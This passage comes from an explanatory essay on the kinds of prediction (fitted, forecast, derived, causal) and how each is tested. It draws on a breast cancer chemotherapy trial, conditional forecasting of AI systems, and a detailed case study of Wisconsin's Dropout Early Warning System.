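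The sodium lamp from an earlier section illustrates the difference. A physicist shines the lamp through two slits and measures five bright bands on the screen, each 2.36 millimetres from the next. She predicts that the sixth will be another 2.36 millimetres along, and it is. Somebody who had never heard of waves could have made the same prediction by continuing the pattern. She then uses wave theory to predict that, with a single narrower slit, the first dark band will be 11.8 millimetres from the centre. Nobody could have predicted this by continuing the pattern, because all five bands came from a pair of slits.

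An ordinary held-out test can show that a pattern is real and that the analyst did not fit the noise. Mullainathan and Spiess tested their house-price models on 41,808 homes, enough to detect small differences in accuracy, whereas astronomers testing general relativity in 1919 had one eclipse. But many different mechanisms could produce the same pattern, and a held-out test can't distinguish between them.

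Analysts can make the held-out test more demanding by choosing test cases that differ more from the training cases. They can hold out an entire hospital, country or decade, as Andrews and colleagues did with whole groups of people. Open forecasting questions are more demanding still, because their answers do not yet exist. But cases that differ only in familiar ways can't show what would happen if somebody changed a quantity that has never varied in the data, such as the mass of the sun.

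### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

An analyst cannot check a predicted effect against held-out cases, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. She can instead compare it with the average effect measured in a randomised trial, as Todd and Wolpin did with their model of the Mexican school payments. If the two agree, that is evidence that the model correctly predicts the average effect of that treatment on people like those in the trial. She has less evidence about a larger payment or a different country, where she must again rely on the model's assumptions.

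She can also test whether acting on a model helps. Malik praises a breast cancer trial that Cardoso and colleagues published in 2016. It tested a model, trained on only 98 patients, that estimated a woman's risk from the activity of certain genes. The trial enrolled 6,693 women and compared the model's estimates with the doctors' usual assessments. Women whose risk was high on both got chemotherapy, and women whose risk was low on both did not. For the 2,142 women whose two assessments disagreed, the researchers decided at random who got chemotherapy.

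Chemotherapy made no detectable difference for women whose risk was high by the usual clinical assessment but low according to a model based on their genes. Doctors could therefore use the model to spare about 46% of the women at high clinical risk from chemotherapy. But chemotherapy also didn't help women whose risk was high only according to the model, so a doctor who relied on the model alone would have treated them unnecessarily. No measure of the model's accuracy could have revealed this, because the model predicted risk and doctors needed to know who would benefit from treatment.

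A conditional forecast can also score well without identifying a cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses forecasts such as the chance of a bad economy in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. Suppose a bad economy in 2026 makes voters turn to the Democrats and then continues into 2027. The 2026 economy is then a confounder, and a forecaster who says a bad economy is more likely if the Democrats win would be right, and would score well, even if the Democrats had no influence on the economy.

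AI systems were also worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems had probably improved but were still behind the top superforecasters. Researchers can test causal forecasts in a world they can rerun, and the Institute is using the computer strategy game *Freeciv* for this. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes, which shows the decision's true effect, though only within the game.

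### School dropouts in Wisconsin

In 2012, Wisconsin's education department introduced the Dropout Early Warning System, a program that estimated each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state used it until 2023. The program used more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size. It gave every pupil a score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. School staff could look these up online, and the department advised them to help the high-risk pupils first.

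In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) tested the scores for about 215,000 eighth-graders, aged around 13. This was a stricter test than a random split because the department had trained each year's model on earlier year groups, and the pupils' graduation outcomes came nearly five years after their scores.

| Label | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
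|---|---|---|
| Low risk | about 83% | nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | about 6% | 83% |
| High risk | about 11% | under 70% |

The AUC was 0.80, somewhat below the 0.86 that the system's developer had estimated. The score therefore worked as a fitted prediction, at least for ranking pupils, but its probabilities were badly off. Among pupils who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, white pupils had scores of around 0.35 and other pupils around 0.6. A school that worked down the ranking would therefore have helped white pupils before others at equal risk, which the AUC for all pupils together does not reveal.

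The department also expected the labels to raise graduation rates, but the accuracy of the scores is not evidence that the labels did so. If a warning leads a school to help a pupil graduate, the warning turns out to be wrong. The better the schools had used the labels, the smaller the gap in graduation rates between high-risk pupils and the rest would have been.

For some pupils, the way the program assigned labels was close to random assignment. It added a margin of about 0.03 to each score and labelled the pupil high-risk if the total was below 0.785. Pupils with scores of 0.754 and 0.756 were practically alike, but the first was labelled high-risk and the second moderate-risk. Comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off like this is called a *regression discontinuity design*. It doesn't require a list of confounders, as long as nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off.

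Perdomo and colleagues compared 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. They estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6), and that moving a pupil from low to moderate risk raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect, but they may also have had a large one, since 4.8 points is about the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 4.8 points, the researchers would have needed about four times as many pupils near the cut-off.

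The state's overall graduation rate could not have settled the question either. The label went to 11% of pupils, so even if it had raised their graduation rate by 4.8 points, the state's rate would have risen by only about half a point. Ordinary year-to-year changes could easily hide that.

The method also measures only the effect on pupils close to the cut-off, who are not those at greatest risk. But randomised trials of other early warning systems have been similarly disappointing. The US Department of Education ran one with 73 schools and about 38,000 students. After a year, slightly fewer students were missing a lot of school in the schools with a system, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. Another trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

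One possible reason is that identifying pupils who need help does not by itself help them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that Wisconsin gave schools no firm instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did in response. Without such records, researchers can't tell whether the schools did nothing or did things that didn't work.

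Nobody had a theory of dropping out from which to deduce a graduation rate, as Einstein deduced an angle. The closest thing to a derived prediction is Perdomo and colleagues' argument about a simpler system. They found that facts about a pupil's school and district predict graduation almost as well as all the features together. Within one school, test scores and other individual features are only weakly related to who graduates. Assuming that extra help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate, they conclude that the state could choose whole schools to help, without any individual scores, and raise graduation by at least as much. They note that five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts.

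The argument is useful partly because it holds whether the help adds two points or eleven. But nobody has tested its conclusion by measurement, and the assumption about equal effects could be wrong. Tutoring, for example, may work best for pupils who have suddenly started to miss lessons, and a school's average would not identify them. The state could find out by randomly assigning some districts to help whole schools and others to help individual pupils with high-risk scores, then comparing graduation rates. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying the argument to places very different from Wisconsin, such as New York City.

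### The tests side by side

| Meaning | Test | Hidden assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted prediction | Average error on held-out cases | New cases come from the same source as the old ones, and the test cases are independent of the training cases | Leakage, or a change of setting, makes the model much less accurate in use than in the test |
| Forecast | Score on questions that were still open when the forecaster answered | The questions resemble the ones people will need answers to | Skill at questions about the next few months does not extend to later years or to conditional questions |
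| Derived prediction | Gap between the calculated and measured values, relative to their uncertainties | The auxiliary assumptions and the error bars are right | The values disagree and nobody knows which premise is at fault, or they agree but a rival theory predicts the same value |
| Prediction of an effect | Difference between randomised groups, or between outcomes with and without the model | The people and conditions in the trial resemble those where the policy will apply | A model identifies the people at risk accurately, but acting on it does not help them |
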